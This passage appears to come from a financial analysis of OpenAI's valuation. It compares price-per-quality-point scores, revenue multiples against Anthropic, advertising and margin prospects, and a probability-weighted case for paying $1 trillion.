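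By this measure, SSI was the cheapest of the five companies PitchBook compared, at $13.9 billion per point, although the AI company had no revenue and the lowest score, 2.3. Databricks, which scored 8.9, cost more per point. Morningstar reported that OpenAI came last among its peers on quality, but it was fourth of the five in PitchBook's table. In July, Rolfes lowered OpenAI's score to 4.53, or $188 billion per point, but OpenAI moved up to third because xAI's score fell further.

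### The case for buying

Despite rating OpenAI "underweight", Rolfes set out one of the more detailed defenses of its price. In July he calculated the annualized revenue that OpenAI would need to be worth $1 trillion at different price-to-sales ratios:

- $29 billion at OpenAI's own ratio of 34
- $49 billion at Anthropic's ratio of 20.5
- $67 billion at a ratio of 15, which he considered normal for a mature technology company

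He thought OpenAI could reach $49 billion in 12 to 18 months, but it reached about $50 billion in under three. A buyer at $1 trillion would therefore have paid about the same multiple for OpenAI in the autumn as private investors had paid for Anthropic in the spring. By then Anthropic had become more expensive. Colliander reported that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of about $2 trillion, which is 29 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. On the same basis, OpenAI would have been valued at 25 times revenue at $1 trillion and 31 times at November's $1.25 trillion. This helps the case for choosing OpenAI over Anthropic, but both could still be overpriced.

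ChatGPT's users are the most distinctive asset a shareholder would get. Rolfes estimates that answering questions from 910 million free users costs about $2.9 billion. If that is a yearly figure, it is about $3 per person, and the $3 billion of annualized advertising revenue OpenAI had by December already covers it. Further advertising growth could then help pay for research, and OpenAI would spend almost nothing to find subscribers among its free users.

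OpenAI hopes for far more, projecting $100 billion of advertising revenue by 2030. Google took about 17 years to reach that level and Meta about 15. Google then had 4.3 billion monthly users and Meta 3.3 billion, so they earned roughly $23 and $30 per user. With 1.2 billion weekly users, OpenAI would need about $83 per user. People often ask ChatGPT what to buy, which should make its advertising valuable, but probably not that valuable within four years. OpenAI is also behind its projection of $2.5 billion for 2026. The annualized figures for August and December suggest it took in only about $1 billion.

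Lower computing costs could help more. Rolfes estimated that OpenAI would need a gross margin of 54% to break even on about $30 billion of revenue, but only 42% on $100 billion, because its other costs would be spread over more sales. The leaked first-quarter margin was 39%. A chip that OpenAI is developing with Broadcom could raise the margin from 2027, and newer models already do the same work for less. But Anthropic and Google are cutting their costs too, and OpenAI has been passing some of its savings on to customers through lower prices, which leaves less for shareholders.

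The best argument for paying $1 trillion is that more capable models could make OpenAI worth several times as much. For example, an investor might see a 20% chance that its models take over a large share of paid office work and the company is worth $6 trillion after five years, and an 80% chance that it is worth $500 billion. The average outcome would be $1.6 trillion, enough for a return of 10% a year before dilution, even though the investor would most likely lose half the money. Since this example already treats disappointment as the likely result, critics would have to show that the chance of an enormous success is too small, or that competitors would take most of the gain.

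Jill Chase of CapitalG, Alphabet's growth fund, made a related argument in December. Lichtenberg quotes her as saying that public markets need "a massive evolution" in how they look at AI companies, because innovation is too fast for revenue to be predictable. Unpredictable revenue is a good reason to consider a wide range of outcomes, but it is not in itself a reason to pay more, because revenue can come in above or below expectations and investors usually want a lower price for taking more risk. Under the odds in the example, $1 trillion is a fair price but not a bargain. If the chance of success is 10% instead of 20%, the average outcome falls to $1.05 trillion, and the buyer can expect to earn about 1% a year.
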